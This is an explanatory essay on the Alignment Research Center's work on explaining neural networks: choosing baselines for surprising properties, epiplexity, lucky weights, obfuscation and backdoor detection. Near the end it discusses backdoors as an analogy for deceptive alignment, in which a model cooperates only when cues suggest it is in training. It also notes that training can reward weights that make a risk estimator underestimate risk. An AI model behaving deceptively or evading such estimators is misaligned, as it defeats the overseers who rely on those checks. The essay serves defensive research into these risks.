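For a developer to learn anything about a trained network from the soundness clause, the clause would have to refer to a baseline distribution of networks instead of random circuits. The choice of baseline determines which properties count as surprising. The baseline could be networks with random weights, networks trained by the same method from other seeds, or a distribution specified to fit the network in question.

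### Random initial weights

Gradient descent starts from random weights, so their distribution is an obvious baseline. Dunbar and Aaronson propose it because neural networks are closer than reversible circuits to what people care about in practice. To use this baseline, we need to calculate how rare a property is. The calculation for reversible circuits multiplied the probabilities for separate inputs, which works only if a random circuit's outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Dunbar and Aaronson work out when the outputs of random neural networks are also nearly independent.

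Dunbar and Aaronson study networks with n units in every layer. A unit's preactivation is the weighted sum of its inputs, and its activation function, σ, is the nonlinear function it applies to that sum. The network's outputs are the preactivations at the last layer. The weights follow a normal distribution with mean zero, the units have no constant offsets, and every input vector has length √n. Dunbar and Aaronson choose the spread of the weights so that the preactivations have a variance of 1 at every layer. For ReLU, which outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, this gives Kaiming initialisation, a standard way to set a network's starting weights.

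A network is a fixed function once its weights are drawn, so "nearly independent outputs" describes how the outputs vary across random draws of the weights. Suppose we fix a few inputs, draw many networks, and record each network's outputs on them. The outputs are independent if knowing a network's output on one input doesn't help us predict its output on another.

Dunbar and Aaronson prove that wide, deep networks approach independence exactly when the activation function σ is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard normal distribution. The covariance between the preactivations on two inputs then shrinks exponentially with depth. If the average isn't zero, the covariance converges to a positive number. The theorem excludes pairs of inputs that are multiples of each other.

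ReLU's average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, so a unit in the next layer receives about 0.399 times the sum of its incoming weights, plus a part that depends on the input. The shared part, which is the same for every input, accounts for 1/π of the preactivation's variance, or about 32%. If two inputs have unrelated preactivations at one layer, their preactivations therefore have a covariance of 0.32 at the next. Subtracting 0.399 from ReLU removes the shared part. The function tanh, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, needs no shift because its positive and negative halves cancel. GeLU has an average of about 0.28, so it does need one.

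The proof follows the covariance from layer to layer. If it is k at one layer, it is C(k) = c₀ + c₁k + c₂k² + … at the next, where the coefficients are never negative and add up to 1. The constant term c₀ is the square of σ's average divided by the average of σ². When c₀ = 0, a covariance of zero stays at zero, and any covariance between 0 and 1 gets smaller at each layer because C curves upwards and C(1) = 1. When c₀ is positive, the covariance can't converge to zero.

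For two inputs with a covariance of 0.5, this formula gives a covariance of about 0.81 after five more layers of ReLU and about 0.18 after five layers of shifted ReLU. A particular output then has opposite signs on the two inputs in about 20% of random ReLU networks and 44% of shifted ones, compared with 50% under full independence.

Depth alone isn't enough, because a network of finite width n has further dependence of order 1/n. The width generally has to grow exponentially with depth for the outputs to get exponentially close to independence. A network of width n therefore reduces its dependence only to some power of 1/n, whereas random reversible circuits of polynomial size have exponentially small dependence, so matching them might take an exponentially wide network. The derivation also relies on an approximation from a physics-style textbook by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, which drops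 terms of order 1/n² on the assumption that they stay small.

Dunbar and Aaronson use these networks to state a new conjecture, which covers tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and depth proportional to log n. A network has the property if no input of +1s and −1s makes all n outputs negative. The verifier has to satisfy the same two clauses as for circuits. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether such a verifier exists.

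As written, the property is too common. Each of the 2^n inputs has a 1 in 2^n chance of giving an all-negative output, so a random network has one such output on average. About 37% of random networks (1/e) would have none, and so would have the property. A verifier can't accept all of those and also reject 99% of random networks, so if this estimate is right, the conjecture is false for an uninteresting reason. (This calculation is not from the paper.) ARC's circuits avoid the problem because they have 2^(2n) relevant inputs, each with a 1 in 2^n chance of violating the property.

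One repair would be to look only at the first n/2 outputs. The expected number of inputs that make them all negative is 2^(n/2), and if the outputs were independent, the chance of there being none would be about e^(−2^(n/2)). The theorem doesn't show that the chance is this small, because it holds for a fixed set of inputs as the network grows, and here the number of inputs grows exponentially with the width. The set also contains both x and −x for every input x. The theorem excludes such pairs, and in these networks their outputs are exact opposites.

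The theorem doesn't cover trained weights either. It fixes the inputs and draws the weights independently of them, whereas training adjusts the weights to suit the inputs. A rough calculation shows that a small change to random weights is enough to make the theorem's probabilities irrelevant. Suppose a deep tanh network has a million units in its last hidden layer and one output, and someone labels 100 inputs +1 or −1 at random. A network with random weights gets all 100 signs right with probability about 2^(−100). Now suppose a program adjusts only the final million weights to match the labels exactly, which means solving 100 linear equations in a million unknowns. If the hidden layer's outputs on the 100 inputs are nearly unrelated, as the theorem implies, the smallest adjustment that guarantees all 100 signs is only about 1.4% as long as the vector of final weights, so the network is still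 almost entirely random.

By this baseline, nearly everything that training achieves is surprising, including low loss. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) originally motivated its question about networks this way, and it still uses random weights as a starting presumption. Writing for ARC, Winer lists facts that should have a structural reason, including a network whose behaviour is many standard deviations from what an estimator for random weights predicts, and a random reversible circuit that leaves every input unchanged. He accepts that such predictions rest on very flawed arguments, and claims only that when a prediction fails, a better argument would explain the failure.

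But if every successfully trained network is an outlier, a developer who learns that a particular one is an outlier learns only that someone trained it. As with random circuits, the soundness clause would let a verifier accept any trained network.

### Other runs of the same training method

Comparing a network with others trained the same way avoids this. The baseline is then the distribution of T(s), the weights that the training method T produces from a random seed s. T has to include everything the developers do to choose the network, such as discarding runs that go badly.

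By this standard, low loss is ordinary. Suppose 95% of seeds lead to a loss below some threshold. The completeness clause requires the verifier V to accept every network with a loss that low, which is 95% of the baseline. The soundness clause allows V to accept at most 1% of the baseline. No algorithm can do both, however long its advice or running time. More generally, if a fraction p of training runs produce networks with some property, V can satisfy both clauses only if p is at most 1%. This argument is not ARC's, but it uses only the definitions of the two clauses. Changing the 1% limit wouldn't help much, because training methods are designed to make p close to 100% for low loss.

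Certification could still make sense for properties that training rarely produces. If one run in 100,000 gave a network that misbehaved whenever its input contained a certain phrase, that network would stand out from the others. But this baseline can't reveal a fault that the training method produces reliably, because no network would stand out for having it. Such faults may be the ones a developer most needs to know about.

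The developers would also have to train more networks to find out how rare a property is. We can estimate the chance of property P on paper for random reversible circuits, but nobody has a comparable calculation for the results of training. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs produce a property, they would need about 300 runs in a row without it.

The baseline is more useful for estimating an average than for certifying a surprising property. The train-and-explain version of the matching sampling principle (MSP) uses the estimation task, and limits the estimator's squared error on average over seeds. The estimator G returns a number and doesn't have to reject anything, so it no longer matters that low loss is typical. G also doesn't need to check its advice, because the advice always comes from the explaining algorithm E, whereas V has to be reliable for every possible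 advice string.

However, averaging over seeds allows a new shortcut, because E can be accurate without using anything about the particular network. Suppose the networks that T produces answer 98% of questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between seeds. E could ignore the seed and always write "98%", and its average squared error would be one millionth. A sampler that checks m answers has an expected squared error of 0.98 × 0.02/m, so it would have to check about 20,000 answers to do equally well.

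The MSP blocks most of this. G has to match sampling at every level of precision, and "98%" is no longer accurate enough beyond 20,000 runs. Adding a random context c to the input also means that E would need far too many stored answers. Only the informal requirement that G be mechanistic rules out what remains, because assuming that this training run turned out like the others means assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen.

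### A distribution in which the weights are typical

In the Alignment Research Center's post, Winer proposes fitting the baseline distribution to the network. Even if the trained weights would be extraordinary under one distribution, they may be typical of another. If someone can describe a distribution they are typical of, that description could serve as the explanation π. G would then need only an estimation method that works on average for that distribution, rather than one that works in the worst case, where the weights could be anything.

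The proposal draws on two measures from the theory of computation. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, while a string of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits.

Winer says it is a simple exercise to show that any strange property of a network lowers its Kolmogorov complexity. The exercise might go as follows. Suppose the weights take up N bits, and a fraction 2^(−k) of all settings have the property. A program can go through every setting in order, list those with the property, and output the one at a given position. The list has 2^(N−k) entries, so the position takes N − k bits to write down. The program must also include a test for the property, which adds a fixed number of bits. If a fraction 2^(−1,000) of settings have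 the property and the test is short, the program is nearly 1,000 bits shorter than the weights themselves.

Something can be complex without having much structure, though. Coin flips have the highest complexity of all, but their only pattern is that they are random. *Sophistication* is meant to measure structure. It is the length of the shortest program that specifies a set S in which x looks like a random member. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) gives the condition as K(x | S) > log₂|S| − c, where K(x | S) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given S, and c is a small allowance. This means that someone who knows S can't describe x much more briefly than by giving its position in S.

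S can be the set of all strings of the same length for a string of coin flips, and the set containing only the string itself for a million zeros. A short program can specify either set, so both strings have low sophistication. A string has high sophistication only if every set in which it looks typical takes a long program to specify.

### A planted direction

A toy example, which is not ARC's, shows how this would work. The network has 1,000 inputs, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and 1,000 hidden units. A unit fires if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive, and the network outputs 1 if more than 600 units fire.

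First suppose that all million weights are independent draws from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 0.032. For any given input, each unit then has an even chance of firing, independently of the others. The chance that more than 600 fire is about one in ten billion.

Suppose we now choose a + or − sign for each input at random. For every unit, we add 0.016 to its weights on the inputs marked + and subtract 0.016 from its weights on those marked −. This shifts each weight by only half a standard deviation, so no individual weight looks unusual. But all 1,000 units now respond to the same direction in the space of inputs. Let t be the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its sign, divided by √1,000, which gives t a variance of 1. Each unit's weighted sum is now 0.5t plus a random part with variance of about 1. When t is above about 0.51, as it is for about 31% of inputs, more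 than 60% of the units tend to fire.

An estimator that treats the units as unrelated would return one in ten billion when the true answer is 31%. Giving it the signs fixes this. If we subtract the shift, the remaining weights are typical draws from the original bell curve, and for any given value of t the units are unrelated again. The estimator can then calculate, for each value of t, how often the network outputs 1, and average the results.

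The 1,000 signs take 1,000 bits to write down, while a million weights at 16 bits each take 16 million. An encoding of the weights that uses the signs is about 160,000 bits shorter than one that encodes each weight separately, so specifying the direction saves many times more bits than it takes.

Sophistication alone wouldn't require the advice to list the signs, because the weights are also typical of a family with a one-sentence description: the signs are chosen at random, and every weight is shifted by half a standard deviation according to the signs. That description is enough for the question above, where the answer is 31% whatever the signs are, but not when the question comes with a context. For example, if c fixes the first 500 inputs, the network outputs 1 about 76% of the time when those inputs contribute +1 to t, and less than 2% of the time when they contribute −1. Telling which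 case applies requires knowing the first 500 signs. So π has to contain whatever is needed to answer typical questions, which can be more than it takes to make the weights look typical.

In this example, G could compute the signs from the weights. Averaging the 1,000 weights attached to one input leaves a shift about 16 times as large as the remaining noise, and doing this for all the inputs takes about as many steps as running the network once. The example therefore shows how a description can help, but not how hard descriptions are to find in general.

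Even a correct description is of limited use without an estimator for the distribution it specifies. The Alignment Research Center has studied the related problem of estimating how often a random point lies on the positive side of each vector in a set of random vectors. It believes that, apart from some details, it can solve this when the vectors follow a normal distribution with one special direction of a certain form, but it has no general solution for normal distributions of arbitrary shape.

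### Descriptions with a time limit

The program in Winer's exercise must go through 2^N settings, which is impossible in practice for any real network. Kolmogorov complexity and sophistication both ignore running time, and no algorithm can compute either of them in general. Winer therefore turns to time-bounded versions. The t-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t(|x|) steps, where |x| is the length of x and t is a chosen function. For t-bounded sophistication, the program that specifies the set S must meet a similar time limit.

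The difference is large for AlphaZero. With no time limit, the short program that trains the network is a complete description of it. Finzi and colleagues observe that classical information theory appears to imply that AlphaZero learned little or nothing. They think this is clearly wrong, because training produced a large network that plays better than any human.

A time limit rules out the short program, because that program has to repeat the whole of training. The description must then include things that the short program would have computed. This matches Winer's earlier suggestion of a sequence of longer but faster programs, with one program for each time limit. He suggests that the advice could be a sequence of time-bounded sophistication constructions. Each would specify a distribution that the weights seem typical of, as far as a program can detect within that time limit.

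The Game of Life shows why the longer descriptions are useful. Someone with unlimited time can predict the grid by applying its rules step by step. Finzi and colleagues point out that someone with less time would do better to learn which objects appear, such as gliders, and how they move and interact. A catalogue of these objects is longer than the rules, and it only helps someone who doesn't have time to run the full simulation.

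Winer cites their paper as a recent formal treatment of this kind of measure. They consider a random variable X, such as a dataset, and every program P that can both sample from a distribution and calculate the probability of any given outcome within a time limit T. (This T is a limit and not a training method.) They choose the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to specify X given the program. For the program that minimizes the sum, they call the first term the *epiplexity* of X and the second its *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity measures the structure that someone with limited time can use, and time-bounded entropy measures what looks random to them.

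Pseudorandom numbers show how epiplexity differs from plain compression. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random key into a long string that, without the key, no fast test can distinguish from coin flips. The string has low time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, because anyone with the key can produce it quickly. Finzi and colleagues prove that its epiplexity is nevertheless almost constant and its time-bounded entropy nearly maximal.

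This matters for ARC's idea of using an efficient compression of the weights as π, because some compressible weights need no explanation. Pseudorandom weights can be compressed to the key that generates them, so ARC's approach would use that key as π. But a fast estimator that works for truly random weights should work for these without the key. If its error were large enough to detect with a moderate number of samples, comparing its estimate with the samples would be a fast way to distinguish these weights from random ones, and by definition no fast test can do that. Finzi and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that quicksort, a sorting method that makes random choices, must run nearly as fast with pseudorandom numbers as with truly random ones. Epiplexity therefore seems closer than compressibility to the amount that π has to contain.

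Epiplexity is a property of a distribution, so it doesn't apply directly to one fixed network. One option would be to let X be the weights that a training method produces over random seeds. The baseline would again be the distribution of training outcomes, but the task would now be to describe that distribution. The training method is itself a short program for sampling from it, but it usually exceeds any useful time limit and provides no quick way to calculate the probability of a given set of weights.

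Little has been proven about how much structure of this kind there can be. Assuming that certain standard cryptographic functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that for some sequences of random variables, epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the length of X. For ten trillion bits, the logarithm is only about 43. They expect much more structure in real data, but their evidence is experimental. Proof is harder still without a time limit, because a theorem of Chaitin's implies that nobody can prove any particular string has a sophistication above a certain constant, often no more than a few thousand bits.

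Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks on the data and measuring how many bits it takes to encode the training process. Their simplest estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. For each compute budget, they look for the model size and amount of training data that give the shortest total description. The result resembles Winer's sequence in having one description for each amount of computing time, but it describes a dataset rather than the weights of a particular network.

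An explainer that built π during training would also need a way to measure, at each step, whether its description was improving. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that existing ways of estimating epiplexity don't naturally give gradient descent a signal that takes little compute for each batch of data, and looks for a substitute formula that does.

An estimator designed for random weights in one fixed architecture also can't take as input a program that describes a distribution. In the example with the planted direction, that program draws random numbers, adds the signs and runs the network. This is why the Alignment Research Center is interested in architectures that can express any computation, such as recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly. It hopes that a method that works for typical weights in such an architecture would work for all weights that aren't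 efficiently compressible.

ARC describes the corresponding claim about random programs as interesting and arguably bold. The estimator would get no advice, and its answer would have to converge to the truth for every program as the estimator got more time. ARC thinks the estimator would probably need to search systematically for structure.

Winer sees a connection between finding such a description and watching a network train. The description might be a list of programs that could have created the network, and the training run records how it was created. He says ARC doesn't fully understand this connection.

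The table compares the three baselines.

| Baseline distribution | What counts as surprising | What goes wrong | What an explanation has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights | Nearly everything training achieves, including low loss | Every trained network is an outlier, and Dunbar and Aaronson's theorem doesn't cover weights that depend on the inputs | Account for the whole difference from random weights |
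| Results of the same training method over random seeds | Only what few runs produce | Low loss is typical, so no verifier can satisfy both clauses, and a fault that every run shares looks normal | Make estimates accurate on average over seeds |
| A described distribution that fits the weights | Anything that would be unusual even for a draw from that distribution | There is no general method for finding the description, or for making estimates from it | Describe the distribution, with enough detail to answer typical questions |

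## Whether search can produce lucky or hidden structure

Explaining a network from its finished weights alone could fail in two ways because a search selected those weights. The search may have picked weights that are unusual only by luck, so that there is no structure to find. Or the weights may contain structure that no feasible analysis can uncover. ARC proposes to handle both cases by watching the training run as it happens.

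### Lucky weights

The following calculation, which is not from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), shows how the lucky weights in ARC's example could mislead a mechanistic estimator. Suppose a network reads 16 bits and outputs 0 or 1, and each setting of the weights gives an unrelated random function. With 2^16 = 65,536 inputs, the average output is typically within one standard deviation, about 0.002, of one half. The algorithm tries 2^20 settings, about a million, and keeps the one with the highest average. The highest of that many draws from a bell curve is usually about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen setting's average output is about 0.5095.

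Nothing in these weights explains the extra 0.0095. Twenty bits of selection are enough to account for it, so by Hilton's rule it doesn't need a reason. An estimator G that has only the weights would start with an estimate of 0.5.

This does no harm at first, because a sampler needs about 2,800 runs before its typical error falls to 0.0095. After that, the sampler is more accurate. With 22,000 runs, G can check a third of the inputs and count the rest as half ones and half zeros, but its squared error is about 3.6 times the sampler's. G doesn't match the sampler's accuracy until it has run nearly four-fifths of the inputs.

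An explaining algorithm E that had access to the search could fix this by recording that the weights are the best of 2^20 random settings, without having to record the average itself. G could then start from 0.5095. That starting point would be very accurate, because the best of a million draws varies by only about a quarter of a standard deviation from one search to the next.

This example led ARC to refine its view of what an explanation π should contain. π should still leave out randomness that arose by accident, like the 49% in the circuit that depends on only ten input bits. But if something the training process did gave the weights unusual randomness, π should include that fact.

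Memorisation is a more ordinary case. For the network that learned 10,000 coin-flip labels, E could record which examples the network was trained on. G could then count those as correct and assign 50% accuracy to all other examples.

### Why the advice need not be checkable

To confirm a report that the weights are lucky, G would have to run the network on enough inputs to detect the excess, which is the work the advice was meant to save. This is one reason ARC doesn't require verifiable advice in the train-and-explain version of the MSP. Another is that this version already guarantees accuracy on average over seeds.

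Eric Neyman, who wrote the post, would also allow unverifiable advice in the mainline version, which has no training algorithm. He imagines an omniscient oracle that picks the random function whose average is furthest from one half. If π may contain the claim that a brute-force search chose the weights, he sees no reason why it shouldn't contain the claim that an oracle did.

ARC does not fully derive the extra factor of |θ| in running time that verifiable advice would require, but we can do so for random functions. The chance that a random setting lies at least k standard deviations above the mean is roughly e^(−k²/2). The best of 2^b settings lies about where this chance equals 1 in 2^b, which gives k ≈ √(1.4b). For b = 20 this is 5.3, slightly above the true 4.9, and the approximation improves as b grows. The weights have |θ| bits, so a search can choose among at most 2^|θ| settings, and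 the best of these is about √(1.4|θ|) standard deviations above the mean.

Suppose the network has N possible inputs. One standard deviation of the average output is 1/(2√N), so guessing 0.5 for the luckiest setting gives a squared error of about 1.4|θ|/(4N). A sampler with m runs has an expected squared error of 1/(4m). The guess is at least as good as sampling until m reaches N/(1.4|θ|). Beyond that point, if G can't rely on a report that the setting is lucky, it has to run most of the N inputs to match the sampler's error, which is around |θ| times as many runs as the sampler makes, ignoring constant factors.

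Luck matters less when G has to answer questions about many contexts. Suppose there are a million contexts, each with its own independent average. Twenty bits of selection can still push the overall average 4.9 of its standard deviations out, but this shifts the average for each context by only about 0.005 of a standard deviation. So luck is a serious problem only if the number of contexts that really make a difference is not much larger than the number of bits of selection. (This calculation is not ARC's either.)

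Fewer people can use advice that can't be verified. A developer who ran E has a reason to trust π, but an outside auditor who receives π from the developer may be unable to tell whether the reported luck is real or invented without repeating the training run.

### Disguised structure

A network can also have a good explanation that nobody can find from its weights. Cryptographers study obfuscation, which disguises programs in this way.

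An indistinguishability obfuscator is a fast program that turns any circuit into another circuit with the same behaviour. If two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no fast test can distinguish an obfuscation of one from an obfuscation of the other. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) notes that Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed such an obfuscator in 2021 from well-studied assumptions about which problems are hard to compute.

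This guarantee is weaker than the one Winer describes for the Alignment Research Center, under which the scrambled program reveals only its inputs and outputs. Cryptographers have proved that no obfuscator can achieve that for every program. But the weaker guarantee is still a problem for ARC. Suppose two networks of the same size behave identically, one through a simple mechanism and the other through a very obscure one, and someone obfuscates both. If a fast explainer succeeded on the first and failed on the second, and we could quickly check its success, we could run it to tell them apart quickly, which the guarantee rules out. So the explainer must do about equally well on both, even though the first network's original mechanism is simple.

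Obfuscation doesn't refute the no-coincidence conjecture, which requires only that an advice string exist. For an obfuscated circuit, the advice could contain the original circuit and the obfuscator's random choices. A verifier could check these by repeating the obfuscation, and would then need only an explanation of the original circuit. Whoever ran the obfuscator could easily write down this advice, but finding it from the obfuscated circuit alone may be infeasible.

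### What a defender can detect

Christiano and colleagues study a precise version of this problem. A *backdoor* is a change that makes a function behave differently on a particular input, called the trigger. They define a game in which an attacker inserts a backdoor and a defender tries to detect it:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f, with outputs 0 or 1, from some class of functions.
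2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender sees the function's full description and can draw random inputs. The class is defendable if some defender wins with high probability against every attacker. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who chose it could make f and f* interchangeable, leaving the defender to guess. The defender receives a specific input because Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that some backdoors cannot be detected from the model alone.

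With unlimited computing time, the defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender repeatedly relearns the function from small random samples, which rarely include an input that the attacker changed, and takes a majority vote on what the output should be. If the majority answer differs from the actual output, the defender reports a backdoor. A fast defender can use the same method for any efficiently learnable class.

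Christiano and colleagues prove that the class of polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscators and certain other standard cryptographic tools exist. This means some attacker can prevent every fast defender from doing much better than chance, even though the defender has the whole circuit and the suspicious input.

Defence is much easier for decision trees, which check one input bit at a time until they reach an answer, called a leaf. For example, suppose the inputs are uniformly random, the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and the attacker can change the output on at most one input in 2^40, about a trillion. The trigger leads to one leaf in the original tree f and another in the altered tree f*, and the trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves. At most one input in 2^40 can do so, which means the paths to the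 two leaves must include at least 40 checks between them, and one path must have at least 20. A random input has less than a 0.1% chance of going through 20 checks in f. The long path is therefore almost always in f*, and the defender can report a backdoor whenever an input goes through at least 20 checks there.

Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it relies on how the function computes its answer, without running the function on any other input. They have few other examples of mechanistic defences. A natural extension to logical formulas would flag any input that gives some gate an unusual combination of values. Thomas Read found a backdoor that this check misses, although rewriting the formula makes it visible.

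The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is interested in backdoors as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that an AI system behaves cooperatively when subtle cues suggest it is in training, and uncooperatively when those cues are missing. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* says that the results are only as informative as the analogy is strong. In the game, the attacker's method has to work for a random trigger, but nothing similar restricts the cues that a deceptive model might use. Christiano and colleagues are therefore wary of defences that learn the function again, because a similar learning process produced the deception. They think a mechanistic defence that could spot how the model recognises training would carry over better to deceptive alignment.

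The negative result is also hard to apply to trained networks because it relies on an attacker who deliberately uses an obfuscator. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce that kind of obfuscation, but they find it much more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in a looser sense.

They also leave open whether a fast defender exists for shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A network with a fixed number of layers can be written as roughly this kind of circuit, so the theorem doesn't settle the case closest to a single forward pass. (A chatbot that reasons at length runs many passes in sequence, which makes the whole computation much deeper.)

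Training could favour weights that disguise risk even without an attacker. When developers train a network to lower G's estimate of the risk, they reward weights that make G underestimate the risk as well as weights that reduce it.

### Watching the training run

To counter the threat of obfuscation, Winer proposes that E add each new fact to π when the network learns it. These would include scientific facts, such as that a certain chemical makes refrigerators work better but damages the ozone layer, and rules of thumb, such as which moves to consider in a certain kind of Go position. If the network's plan to cause harm relied on a fact people don't know, G's estimate would still reflect that fact. He thinks extracting all these facts from the finished model is probably infeasible, but that E could likely extract them during training.

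Some people have asked Winer whether this amounts to training a second model that is known to be honest. He says this is "very loosely correct". He thinks developers would still need to train an ordinary network, with an architecture chosen for performance. They would probably use the mechanistic model to align the ordinary network, then deploy the ordinary one.

The backdoor game gives some support for watching the training process. In the attack on circuits, a defender who had the secret key that the attacker used to build f* could easily detect the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest studying versions of the game in which the defender learns more about how the function was built. They think access to the whole training process, including the data, may be enough to overcome obfuscation in a trained model.

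But the example is easier to explain than real training, because the attacker starts with a readable design and then scrambles it, so a record of the process includes the readable version. Gradient descent doesn't start from such a design, and the network may be hard to read at every stage. A record of training therefore helps only if E can work out what each update added.

Obfuscated circuits also illustrate the connection between watching training and finding a short description of the network, which Winer says ARC doesn't fully understand. The original circuit and the obfuscator's choices record how someone made the obfuscated circuit and also describe it compactly, so watching it being made is nearly the same as finding a short description. This isn't true of a trained network, because the full training transcript is enormous and the short seed takes too long to unpack.

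### Gradual and sudden learning

ARC's argument that explaining a network takes about as much computation as training it assumes that E can update π as each piece of structure appears. In its earlier post on efficient explanation, ARC called finding explanations a natural candidate for the main technical risk in its plan, because it had no simple intuitive story for why this should be tractable. One worry is that a network might acquire a lot of structure all at once. Networks sometimes show no improvement for most of training and then improve very quickly, which looks as if training found the structure by luck.

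Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, tested this with a task called sparse parity. Each input is n random values of +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the values at k secret positions. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. Someone who guesses two of the three correctly still predicts the label no better than chance, so there seems to be no partial progress to build on.

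Several kinds of small network nonetheless learned the task with ordinary training. Their error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell suddenly. If training picked sets of positions at random, about 67,000 out of a million runs would succeed by luck in less than a tenth of the median time. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials and saw no successes near the start.

Other results count against blind search. In experiments by Barak and colleagues, runs that started from the same initial weights took similar amounts of time even when they used different random examples. Widening the networks eventually stopped making training faster, though it would have kept doing so if each unit were conducting its own search. The weights also changed steadily while the error stayed flat, and the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew in a way that distinguished these runs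 from training on random labels.

Barak and colleagues explain this by analysing the gradient, which determines how each update changes the weights. In the cases they can analyse, the gradient is slightly larger for the secret positions than for the others, even at the start. Each update strengthens the weights on those positions a little, but the network's predictions barely improve until those weights are large. For one idealised type of network, they prove that the error is at least 49% for nearly all the time before the network succeeds.

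This is good news for ARC, because an explainer that followed the weights could detect the structure well before it showed in the loss. But Barak and colleagues knew which quantity to look for, and E would have to find it unaided. The networks were also tiny, and Barak and colleagues leave open how far the findings extend to tasks such as language.

Their theory also covers a case in which the structure appears in a single step. If one update uses on the order of n^k examples, the correct positions emerge immediately. For n = 50 and k = 3, that is about 125,000 examples, ignoring constants, or about as many as a thousand ordinary updates of 128 examples each. So the structure appears suddenly if we count updates but not computation, and an explainer with a similar amount of computation could split the large update into smaller parts.

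Even a true blind search would not necessarily defeat E. The search would find about 14 bits of structure at once, since 2^14 is close to 19,600, but only after thousands of tries, and E could detect which one succeeded. The dangerous case for ARC is an update that takes little computation but adds structure that takes far more computation to recognise. The parity experiments don't rule this out, and ARC has no proof that it can't happen.

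E may also have to replace parts of π as training goes on. When Barak and colleagues trained networks repeatedly on a small fixed set of examples, some first fitted those examples perfectly while still failing on new ones, and learned the general rule only much later. This delayed improvement is called *grokking*. E might first record a list of memorised answers, and would then have to detect when the network had switched to a rule.

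### Models whose early training nobody watched

E can only follow a training run it has access to. David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, asks what would happen if ARC finished its explainer and took it to an AI company that no longer trained models from scratch. The company might only be further training a base model from 2024, so E would have missed the beginning of the model's training.

E could still track the later training, but much of it adapts abilities the base model already has, so π would describe the changes without explaining those abilities. If the base model had already learned to behave differently when certain cues were missing, E would not have tracked that learning.

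If the company had kept the seed, the data and the code, it could in principle repeat the original training with E running alongside. This would take about as much computing time as the first run, plus E's own, and it would have to reproduce the same weights. Saved copies of the weights from different points in training would help less. With one copy for every 1,000 improvements of 20 bits each, E might have to find 20,000 bits of explanation all at once, as in the earlier example of an explainer that starts from the finished network.

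As Matolcsi understands it, ARC thinks that its plans could fail if an early training run is missing, and that it might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

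## What work on small networks has shown

ARC has not yet built an explaining algorithm that can follow the training of a large network. The evidence so far comes from much smaller networks, some random and some trained by gradient descent.

### Circuits that have property P

The evidence closest to the conjecture is Neyman's remark that small reversible circuits drawn at random from those with property P had obvious structure. ARC published no data with the remark, so readers can't tell how large the circuits were, how many ARC examined or how it drew them.

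A rough calculation, which is not ARC's, suggests that luck should be the usual cause of P at small sizes. One obvious kind of structure that would produce P is a single bit among the last n that passes through every gate without mixing with other bits and comes out flipped on one of the last n wires. A random three-bit gate passes a given bit through unmixed with probability 3/35. For n = 6, ARC's recipe has 36 layers, so about one circuit in 10^38 has this structure, while about one in 10^28 has P by luck. For n = 7, this structure is more common than luck, at about one circuit in 10^52 compared with one in 10^56.

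Circuits with P are too rare to find by generating circuits at random and checking each one. Even at n = 4, only about one in 25 million would have P, and most of those would have it by chance. ARC presumably used shorter circuits or a more efficient way of sampling them.

Random sampling also favours the simplest structures, because they are the most common. A circuit that has P for an obscure reason could be so rare that sampling would never find it, but the completeness clause covers that circuit too. The observation is therefore some evidence about typical circuits with P, but little evidence about circuits that a search has selected.

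### Random half-spaces

ARC's first success with the matching sampling principle (MSP) was on a geometry problem. Given k random unit vectors in n dimensions, the task is to estimate the probability that a random point x lies on the positive side of all of them. If the k conditions were independent, the answer would be 2^(−k). This is slightly wrong for any particular set of vectors, because random vectors are rarely exactly perpendicular.

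The estimator that the Alignment Research Center describes considers one vector at a time. It keeps a polynomial in x that approximates a function equal to 1 where all the conditions so far hold and 0 elsewhere. At each step it multiplies the polynomial by the next condition, then replaces the result with the closest low-degree polynomial. At the end it calculates the polynomial's average exactly.

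An example with two vectors, which is not ARC's, shows how this works. Let x follow a standard normal distribution, which doesn't change the answer, and let t be the dot product of x with the first vector. The closest straight-line approximation to the first condition is 0.5 + 0.399t. Multiplying this by the second condition and averaging gives 0.25 + 0.159ρ, where ρ is the dot product of the two vectors. If ρ = 0.1, the estimate is 0.2659, which matches the true probability to four decimal places. Treating the conditions as independent would give 0.25.

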